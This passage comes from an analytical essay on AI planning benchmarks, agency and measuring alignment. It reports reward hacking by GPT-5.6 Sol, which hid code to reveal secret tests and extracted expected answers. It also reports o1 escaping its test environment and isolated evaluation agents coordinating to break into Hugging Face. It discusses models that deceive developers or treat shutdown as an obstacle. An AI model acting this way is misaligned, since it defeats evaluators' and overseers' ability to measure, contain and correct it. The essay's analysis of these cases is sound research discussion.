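A plan can come from recall, search, or learning by trial. A commuter who takes the usual train recalls a plan. If the line closes, the commuter might search for a new one by comparing routes on a map. In a foreign city with no map and unreadable signs, the commuter can learn how the trains work only by riding them. The journey may look the same in each case, so researchers test models on unfamiliar problems to find out whether they are doing more than recalling.

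### Blocks under other names

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has long argued that language models mostly recall plans. His group tests them on Blocksworld, an old planning problem in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The hand can hold one block at a time and pick up only a block with nothing on top of it. In *PlanBench* (2022), the group reported that GPT-4 did poorly on most of its Blocksworld tests.

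The group also wrote a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but changes the words. Picking up a block becomes "attack". An attack requires "province" (the block is clear), "planet" (it is on the table) and "harmony" (the hand is empty), and it leaves the object in "pain" (the hand is holding it). A conventional planning program would do equally well on both versions, since it ignores what the words mean. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reproduces a reply from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in which the vocabulary had unexpectedly triggered a safety filter that stopped the model from answering.

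In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the group tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, on 600 problems that needed 2 to 16 steps. It solved 97.8% of them when they were written in ordinary words and 52.8% in the disguised version. When the researchers replaced the names with new random strings, it solved 37.3%. Earlier models had solved only a few percent of the disguised version and none with random strings.

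The drop from 97.8% to 37.3% shows that o1-preview relied heavily on familiar words. But the random strings could not have been in its training text, so it must have worked out some plans for itself. It probably did not search systematically, because its reasoning was not consistently longer on problems where a search would have examined more positions.

Later models narrowed the gap. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner, when the problems had their ordinary names. Disguising the names still lowered the performance of every language model tested, though less than it had for earlier models.

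### Towers and river crossings

Researchers at Apple made a related case in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size, the models solved none of the puzzles. Near that point, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help much.

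Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the tests were impossible to pass. A tower of $n$ discs takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, so 15 discs take at least 32,767. Even at five tokens a move, the answer would be over 160,000 tokens long, and the models could write only about 64,000. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but the automatic grader marked the models wrong for not finding one. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, the models wrote it.

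These objections don't explain all the failures, because a tower of ten discs takes 1,023 moves, which fits easily within the limit. But a model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would finish such a tower only about 36% of the time, so its failure might be a slip rather than the lack of a plan. The program isn't strong evidence of planning either, because writing it is a standard textbook exercise. Apple's researchers also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could almost always solve a tower that took 31 moves but failed a solvable river crossing that took 11. They suggested that larger river crossings were rare in its training data, which would fit Kambhampati's view.

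Later tests partly supported both sides. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, kept only the solvable river crossings, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs of travellers. The models still had trouble with towers of about eight discs, even when they could work in stages. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed a tower of 20 discs by asking a small model for one move at a time and having several copies vote on each move. They had told the model what strategy to follow, so the result shows that language models can carry out a very long plan reliably, but not that they can devise one.

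### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Researchers can also look for planning inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green".

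The model had therefore chosen a word and then written towards it. Training on prediction can reward this, because a poet's choice of rhyme affects the words that come before it, and a model that anticipates the rhyme will predict those words better. Premise 2 seems right here, since nobody had to add a planning procedure. But choosing between a few rhymes in a familiar kind of verse is far easier than searching through thousands of positions, and the model already knew the rules of rhyme.

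### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, built ARC-AGI-3 to test whether a system can learn rules while acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark as a set of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The player has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

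The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, and tried to make every game unlike existing ones. A player needs to know only very basic things, for example that objects persist and may fall. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed on their first encounter. It published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

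The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level it is:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the model took and $h$ is the number taken by a good, but not the best, human tester. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The limit of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action, so it does not lower the score.

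Later levels count for more. Suppose that a game has five levels, with weights from 1 to 5. A model matches the human on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and never finishes level 4. Its score is:

$$\frac{1\times1 + 2\times0.25 + 3\times0.25}{15} = 15\%$$

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, on the hidden games used to test commercial models. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the model's original score of 0.25%, from before the foundation revised its scoring rules.

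Scores rose quickly after that. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Astra's notes suggest how it played. It invented a shorthand for each game, and one line recorded the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote its own tools for a maze game with guards, which it had not seen before. One tool searched for routes, another modelled the guards' patrols, and a third compared its predictions with what happened. Astra's results in that test can't be fairly compared with people's, because the human players had no computer to program.

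Training on similar games might explain part of the rise. The foundation suspects that such training raised scores on its earlier ARC-AGI puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their standard colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. A developer could also generate millions of imitation games. The hidden games make simple memorisation unlikely, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much the models trained on similar ones.

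Researchers also disagree about what made the games hard. The foundation concluded in March that perceiving the grid was not the problem, since a model with the right strategy could play through the same text interface. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception limits performance more than planning does. If so, the low scores partly reflected models' trouble reading pictures given as lists of numbers, and the rise in scores is weaker evidence about planning.

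### What the model could remember

Astra's 62.7% came from the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows a model each situation, passes on its actions and controls what the model can still see later. Astra scored up to 99.9% on the same hidden games with a different harness, the Provider Adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
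| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why the harness matters so much. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the system summarises a long history and continues from the summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

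The Provider Adapter does the same for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Without extra reasoning, there should have been little private reasoning to keep, so much of the benefit may have come from a better record of the game. TNW also warns against the comparison many reports made between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's comparable score is 62.7%.

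Astra's parameters, or weights, were the same in both tests, so the extra 37 points came from outside them. The Provider Adapter let the model keep what it had already worked out, but did not solve the games for it. The foundation still thinks a future general intelligence should succeed with only the notes it chooses to keep, and it now reports both scores.

Some harnesses give much more help than that. In March, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games, using human ideas about how to play, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that "are available to all API users" (anyone who connects software to the model), as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

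For premise 2, this means training supplied the ability to learn a new game, but engineers had to add a memory before the model could use that ability fully. The memory was a separate invention, but it was fairly simple and required no theory of intelligence. OpenAI also trains its models to work with the memory, so the Standard harness tests them under conditions they were not trained for.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems, even systems that could finish the games. The foundation does not call Astra a general intelligence, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

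In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer OpenAI model had scored 100%. Faisal (2026) writes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score also required the Provider Adapter, and that the winner of the separate competition, whose entries must run offline, scored 72.56%. Competitors can design their systems for the benchmark, so the winning score is weaker evidence of general ability.

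### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures planning less directly. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Longer tasks usually require more steps and more recovery from errors, so a model with a long horizon must be able to keep making progress despite mistakes.

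The researchers run a model several times on each task and fit a curve:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 0.6, the model should complete a one-hour task about 77% of the time, and its 80% horizon would be about 48 minutes.

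The horizon is measured in the time people take, and models usually finish a task much faster, so it isn't the length of time a model can work alone. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

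*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizons of several leading models up to February 2026. METR's chart also includes Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 12 hours |
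| Claude Mythos Preview | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The earlier set gave 109 days for the same period, so the estimated pace depends partly on which tasks the researchers choose. The larger set raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

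METR can estimate a model's time horizon accurately only if the model fails some of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, and its estimated horizon of 12 hours had a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. METR therefore treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to measure. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) found more of this than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

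| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The estimates differ so much because the long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. If METR counts the cheating attempts as successes, the model has few failures on long tasks to bring the curve down. If METR excludes those attempts, several long tasks have no data.

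Neither the lowest nor the highest estimate measures what the model could do if it tried to solve every task as intended. The lowest counts cheating as failure, even though the model might have been able to do the work honestly, and the highest counts it as success, even though the model didn't do the work. METR says none of the estimates is robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

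Witkin objects to the measure more broadly in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people who set the human times were a small, biased sample. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and few penalize mistakes. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for one group of models. Many of these involved cybersecurity and machine learning, which companies train their models on heavily anyway. A rising horizon may therefore partly reflect practice on similar tasks.

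METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results on much longer and more open-ended tasks. A press article, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

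The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the widened premise 2, that capability grows fastest where developers can score performance reliably.

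### Learning after training

Some researchers think that even an AI that plans very well would also need to keep learning from experience. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that language models learn what people have said and then stop learning. Animals keep learning from the results of their actions. If Sutton is right, more training on text will not by itself produce this ability, and someone will have to invent a way to produce it.

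In a 2025 essay, Patel made his own version of the argument, about work. He wrote that employees become valuable over months, as they learn their company's preferences and correct small mistakes, while a model begins each session without that experience. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then sending the student away and writing instructions for the next one. Karpathy, in another 2025 interview with Patel, gave the lack of continual learning as one reason to expect general intelligence to take about a decade. He noted that models have no equivalent of sleep, when people seem to turn the day's events into lasting knowledge.

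Results on ARC-AGI-3 partly address this. To win, Astra had to act, see what happened and revise its idea of the rules, and it did so with its parameters fixed. This is strong evidence that a trained language model can learn from the results of its own actions. But people can finish most of the games in a few minutes, and the benchmark never requires a player to carry lessons from one game to the next.

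Notes and summaries can carry lessons further than that, and they may be enough for facts such as a client's preferred format. They seem less suited to skills that come from practice, as the saxophone example illustrates. Developers could instead keep adjusting the model's parameters while people use it, but Springer and colleagues found that further training can damage abilities a model already has.

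METR's horizons don't settle the matter, because METR compares models with people who are new to a project, such as a recent hire or freelance contractor. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. What an experienced employee has and a newcomer lacks is largely the knowledge that Patel says models fail to accumulate.

Evidence from inside companies is more relevant to Patel's argument. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart suggests. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's own research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. The slower growth might come from vague goals, stricter standards or the models' lack of experience. To separate these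 causes, developers could give a model the same job for several months and check whether it needs less help by the end.

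## Whether advanced capability requires pursuing goals

A model that can plan and learn might still give up when something goes wrong, or drift into a different task. Some critics of premise 2 therefore say advanced capability also needs agency, which means persistently pursuing outcomes across many steps and changing methods when obstacles appear. If lower loss doesn't bring agency, developers have to get it some other way. Agency also matters for alignment, because a system that keeps pursuing the wrong outcome is more dangerous than one that gives up.

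### Three things people call agency

Some people call any system that acts over many steps an agent. A payroll program that runs 500 steps every month is an agent in this weak sense, although it stops if a file is missing.

Others require goal-directed behaviour, meaning that the system reaches a particular outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. For example, a strong chess program reaches checkmate against almost any opponent, whatever moves they try.

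The most demanding requirement is that a system has goals of its own, which stay the same whatever anyone asks of it. The chess program has no such goals. It plays as hard for Black as for White and does nothing to stop someone unplugging it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, similarly distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which stay the same in every context, from the narrow targets of digital systems, which change with the context. He thinks no AI system so far has drives like a creature's.

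People often treat evidence for one kind of agency as evidence for another. An assistant that spends a week repairing a program shows goal-directed behaviour, but its goal may be only what the user typed and may disappear when the user types something else.

### Why long tasks might require wanting something

Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, argues that AI can't become good at long tasks without starting to behave as if it wants things. Soares, who heads MIRI, reasons as follows:

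1. A long task in the real world brings surprises that nobody can plan for in advance.
2. To succeed reliably, a system has to get round each obstacle and then head for the same target again. If every obstacle sent it after a new target, it would rarely reach the one it started with.
3. A system that keeps returning to one target despite obstacles "wants" that target in a behavioural sense, whatever is happening inside it.

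His example is a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals.

Persistence matters more as tasks get longer. If a task has 50 serious obstacles, a system with a 90% chance of recovering from each finishes about 0.5% of the time, while a system with a 99% chance finishes about 61% of the time. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) provides some experimental support for the link. It describes simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability, and scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a software benchmark. The result is preliminary, and the correlation would also be high if some models were better than others at everything.

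The third step of the argument is a definition, and Soares says the connection is almost a tautology. This step gives good reason to expect goal-directed behaviour from systems that do well on long, unpredictable tasks, but it doesn't show that they will have stable goals. Suppose a model is good at answering the question "what should I do next to get this result, given what has just gone wrong?" A simple program could repeatedly ask it this question and carry out the answers. The combined system would keep pursuing the result despite setbacks, but a user could redirect it by changing one line. In the discussion of the post, one defender accepted that such a system would be safe but said it would still count as wanting something.

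The argument is also weaker for tasks with few surprises. A rocket may take years to design, but much of the work happens on paper, where little interrupts it. Soares gives the example of writing a long series of books with lots of foreshadowing, but a writer can decide on the ending first and then plant hints, which takes a plan and a good memory more than persistence.

Soares also claims, with even less argument, that a system may end up pursuing a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. He compares this with human evolution. People who wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends tended to leave more descendants, so an observer might have thought they were trying to have as many descendants as possible. But people later invented birth control, which suggests that they were not. An AI might similarly learn to pursue things that merely went along with success in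 training, and it might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

This second claim matters most for alignment, and it doesn't follow from the first. A reviewer of the post suggested several ways a system could be persistent and still safe. It might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override any conflicting aims. It might be persistent in a way that never makes deceiving people seem worthwhile. Or developers might keep people involved in every important decision and never build fully autonomous systems.

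### Why agents might replace tools

A tool AI only gives people information to act on, as a map application suggests a route to a driver, while an agent AI takes actions itself. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents will replace tools because users prefer results to advice and because agents will also become more intelligent than tools.

The economic part of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step in a process limits how fast the whole process can become. Suppose an analyst takes nine hours to write a report and a manager takes one hour to check it. Dropping the check would save only 10% of the time. If an AI cuts the writing to nine minutes, the check takes 60 of the remaining 69 minutes, and dropping it would make the process more than seven times as fast. So as AI improves, its users gain more by removing people from the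 process.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", human players work with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. From about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because their human opponents made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

The part about intelligence begins with a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. Gwern notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also doesn't account for cost. With a fixed budget, a developer might be able to build a better tool than agent, and Gwern concedes that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

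Agents should also learn faster because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a chemist wants to know the temperature at which a glue melts, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing random temperatures would take roughly 1,000 tests. If the chemist instead chose each temperature based on the last result, halving the remaining range each time, it would take about ten. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned to predict human Go moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions missing from the human games.

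This shows the value of acting over many steps, but a procedure that halves a temperature range has no goals outside the experiment. Many of Gwern's other examples, such as networks that choose which part of a picture to examine, are just as harmless. One critic replied that most of a model's intelligence comes from predicting a fixed dataset, and only a little from learning to act. The economic argument seems stronger because it doesn't depend on any assumption about how intelligence works.

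*Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal, the best plan may be to let the AI carry it out, because the AI is itself one of the available resources.

### General ability without a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) gave the best-known account of how AI could become generally superhuman without being one agent. He called it comprehensive AI services. He starts from the premise that AI systems come from research and development and perform tasks, or services. In slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he points out that research and development is itself a collection of tasks. As developers automate those tasks, AI improves the technology that produces AI, resulting in a system that can supply new services on demand.

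For example, a company looking for a new drug might use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules and a third to plan the trials. Each would finish its task and stop. The general ability would belong to the system of services as a whole, which could develop more services for other problems. *Comprehensive AI services* quotes a passage from the 2019 report saying that agents are one kind of product such a system can offer, but are not needed for progress.

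In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), written after language models had arrived, Drexler said that the technology had diverged far from anything he had expected but that his general model fitted it quite well. This seems partly right. Companies do use language models for many separate tasks chosen by people. But a single language model now performs most of those tasks, and developers train it to work for hours without help. Drexler's model allows for such agents, but to show that the world can do without them, he has to answer Gwern's point about competition. Someone who wants to make money, for instance, would pay a lot for a system that could simply be told to earn it.

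In a later essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Drexler argues that intuition misleads people into expecting intelligent systems to have desires, because every intelligence they knew before AI came from biological evolution. This is a good reason not to assume that AI will have a drive to survive. It is a weaker answer to Soares, whose argument is about what long tasks require of any system, evolved or not.

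*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a deliberately non-agentic design called "Scientist AI". It would try to explain the world from observations, without acting in it or trying to imitate or please people. One part, a world model, would produce theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, expressing its uncertainty as probabilities. Scientists could use it to speed up research, and developers could use it as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the probability was too high.

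Richens and colleagues' theorem that a general agent must contain a world model does not count against the Scientist AI design, because it doesn't imply that every system with a world model is an agent. A bigger difficulty is that people need a system that helps them choose experiments, and a system that repeatedly chooses useful ones is already acting over many steps. This may be harmless if the system only ranks experiments by how informative each would be. Nobody has built a Scientist AI that can compete with the best language models, so the design's practical disadvantages are unknown.

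### Ruthenis's view of language models

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI alignment, agrees with Soares that general intelligence needs agency but denies that language models have it. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Ruthenis (2023) argued that developers could make language models a thousand times larger without endangering the world, as long as they kept the same kind of training. Ruthenis added that such models would never invent whole new fields of science, because they would lack the ability to plan carefully towards real-world outcomes, which is also the ability that would make them dangerous. On this view, a chatbot's good behaviour provides almost no evidence about how a general intelligence would behave.

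The post warns that researchers might correctly conclude that language models are safe, then make a small change that removes the limit on the models' abilities, and still believe the new system is safe.

One critic of the post replied that developers could learn a lot about later systems from careful experiments on current ones, even if a chatbot's everyday politeness shows little. The critic also thought a model might become very capable while doing all its serious planning in written reasoning, because the computation behind each token was too limited to support such planning. Developers could then read the plans, provided the written reasoning was honest. The critic put the chance of this at around 15% for AI able to automate research and development, and another reader thought it was much higher. The rhyming experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku has since shown that a model can plan without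 writing the plan down, though only on a small scale.

Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, defined genuine agency as staying on target even when a task has grown far more complex than any pattern the model memorised in training. Language models seemed to Ruthenis no better at this than they were at the time of GPT-3.5. Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would make them reliable in particular settings but that they would fail elsewhere. Ruthenis also argued that if the models had even the beginnings of agency, the simple programs that ran them in a loop in early 2023, such as AutoGPT, would have brought it out.

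One plausible reason pre-training alone would not produce agency is that the model cannot take actions to improve its predictions. Suppose a text gives a scrambled version of a password and then continues "the password was". A person completing the text could run a search on a computer or offer the writer five dollars for the answer, but a model in pre-training has to predict the next token immediately. The loss also does not reward the model for steering a text towards an ending that would be easier to predict. However, pre-training data includes many records of people pursuing goals, and Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate such people after learning only to predict text.

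A reader of *A Bear Case* drew a different lesson from AutoGPT's failure. Asking early models to think step by step helped somewhat, but they learned to reason at length only when developers trained them with rewards on problems with checkable answers. After that, about a thousand examples of such reasoning were enough to bring out the skill in another model. Agency might likewise have been present in a form that simple prompts couldn't reach. If so, reinforcement learning didn't have to create agency from nothing, and the failure of prompting in 2023 is only weak evidence that the models lacked agency.

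### What agents did in 2025 and 2026

Later results count against the stronger claims in *A Bear Case*. METR's time horizons grew from minutes to many hours. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are also hard to reconcile with the idea that models always fail outside the settings they were trained in, unless its developers had trained it on similar games. But the games have fixed rules, which make it fairly easy for a model to keep pursuing its goal.

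In the 2026 post *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis accepts that current methods could produce superhuman hacking and superhuman research within the existing approach to AI. But he thinks AI still lacks long-term strategy and the ability to notice when it has drifted off course. He suspects that training on checkable tasks can't supply all of this and may damage parts of it. One reader objected that OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, had required thousands of agents to stay coordinated. Ruthenis considered the result a laborious construction from known parts that contained no new idea. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a project can require great persistence but no originality.

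*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026) reviews tests in which AI agents ran simulated vending machine businesses, organised live events and managed a real café and shop, including the staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It concludes that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and treats the gap between models' performance on clean tasks and on messy ones as one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AI. These results fit Ruthenis's narrower claim about strategy, but they also fit simpler explanations, such as poor memory or a lack of practice.

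Other incidents closely resemble the behaviour Soares described. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes how OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

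The agents treated their isolation as an obstacle and got round it, which is clearly goal-directed behaviour. The incident is weaker evidence of stable goals, because the evaluation had given them a score to pursue, and nobody knows whether they would have pursued the same thing in another setting. It also fits Ruthenis's 2023 warning quite well. Chatbots trained mostly on prediction and human feedback had behaved acceptably, but this was a poor guide to how systems would behave once developers added large amounts of reinforcement learning. However, developers can study the systems involved in the break-in, so current AI now provides a good deal of evidence about how agents go wrong.

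### What each answer does to the comparison

If advanced capability needs agency, and no amount of training on loss or reward produces enough of it, then premise 2 fails even in its widened form, because somebody has to invent the missing part. Ruthenis guessed in 2025 that this would take 5 to 15 years. Capability could still be easier than alignment, since the invention might also make alignment harder and research on today's models less relevant, but that conclusion would need a different argument. Ruthenis expects a fairly small number of insights to be enough for capability and thinks that no known alignment technique would work on the result. It is hard to be confident about either claim, because nobody has built such a system or tried to align one.

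The argument is strongest if training produces agency without anyone designing it. Suppose developers reward a model for writing programs that pass their tests. One version of the model persistently tries to write working programs, another tries to pass the tests by any means, and a third tries to make its developers think it has succeeded. As long as the tests are good and the developers are watching, all three get the same reward, and all three beat a model that gives up easily. The reward therefore favors persistence, which makes the model more capable, but it doesn't favor the aligned version over the other two.

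The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this possibility more than the others, though much of the agency came from rewards rather than pre-training. It is less clear how bad the outcome would be. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* separates the claim that power would be useful for many goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will seek it. The second claim depends on which goals the agents have and how rationally they pursue them. A model that persistently tries to pass tests might cause only local damage if its goal ended with each task. Whether learned goals stay the same in new situations is a separate question.

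If advanced capability doesn't need agency, premise 2 still holds but premise 4 becomes much weaker. Users of a system like the Scientist AI would mostly want accurate answers and honest probabilities, and training could reward accuracy directly wherever the truth eventually becomes known. Lower loss would then supply a large part of what people mean by alignment. But a person could still use accurate answers to do harm, and an accurate answer could still omit a serious side effect.

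The first of these systems might also be easy to turn into an agent. If a model can reliably produce the right next step, a short program can carry out that step and query the model again. Developers would then have a technically easier way to build aligned AI, but they would have to keep choosing it while competitors earned more from agents. The hard part of alignment would then be getting companies and governments to refrain from building agents, and neither a lower loss nor a better alignment score would solve that problem.

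## Whether alignment can be measured as capability can

Premise 3 is that alignment has no number comparable to loss. Taken literally, this is false, because developers train language models on a loss for human preferences. The premise can be defended only if lowering that loss, or improving some other alignment score, does not reliably make a system aligned.

### A loss for preferences

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. A second model, the reward model, then learned to give each answer a score $r$, so that the answer people preferred would score higher. Its loss on one pair is:

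$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. The loss is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the choice people made, and it has the same form as the loss for text.

| Score of preferred answer | Score of rejected answer | Probability given to people's choice | Loss |
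|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% | 1.31 |

Developers can lower this number by trial and error, as premise 1 describes for capability. Because people disagree, the number has a floor above zero, as the loss for text does. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If they split in the same proportion on every pair, that proportion would be roughly 84 to 16, and no reward model could get its average loss below about 0.45.

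Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The reward models had also learned preferences that other people shared. They correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors.

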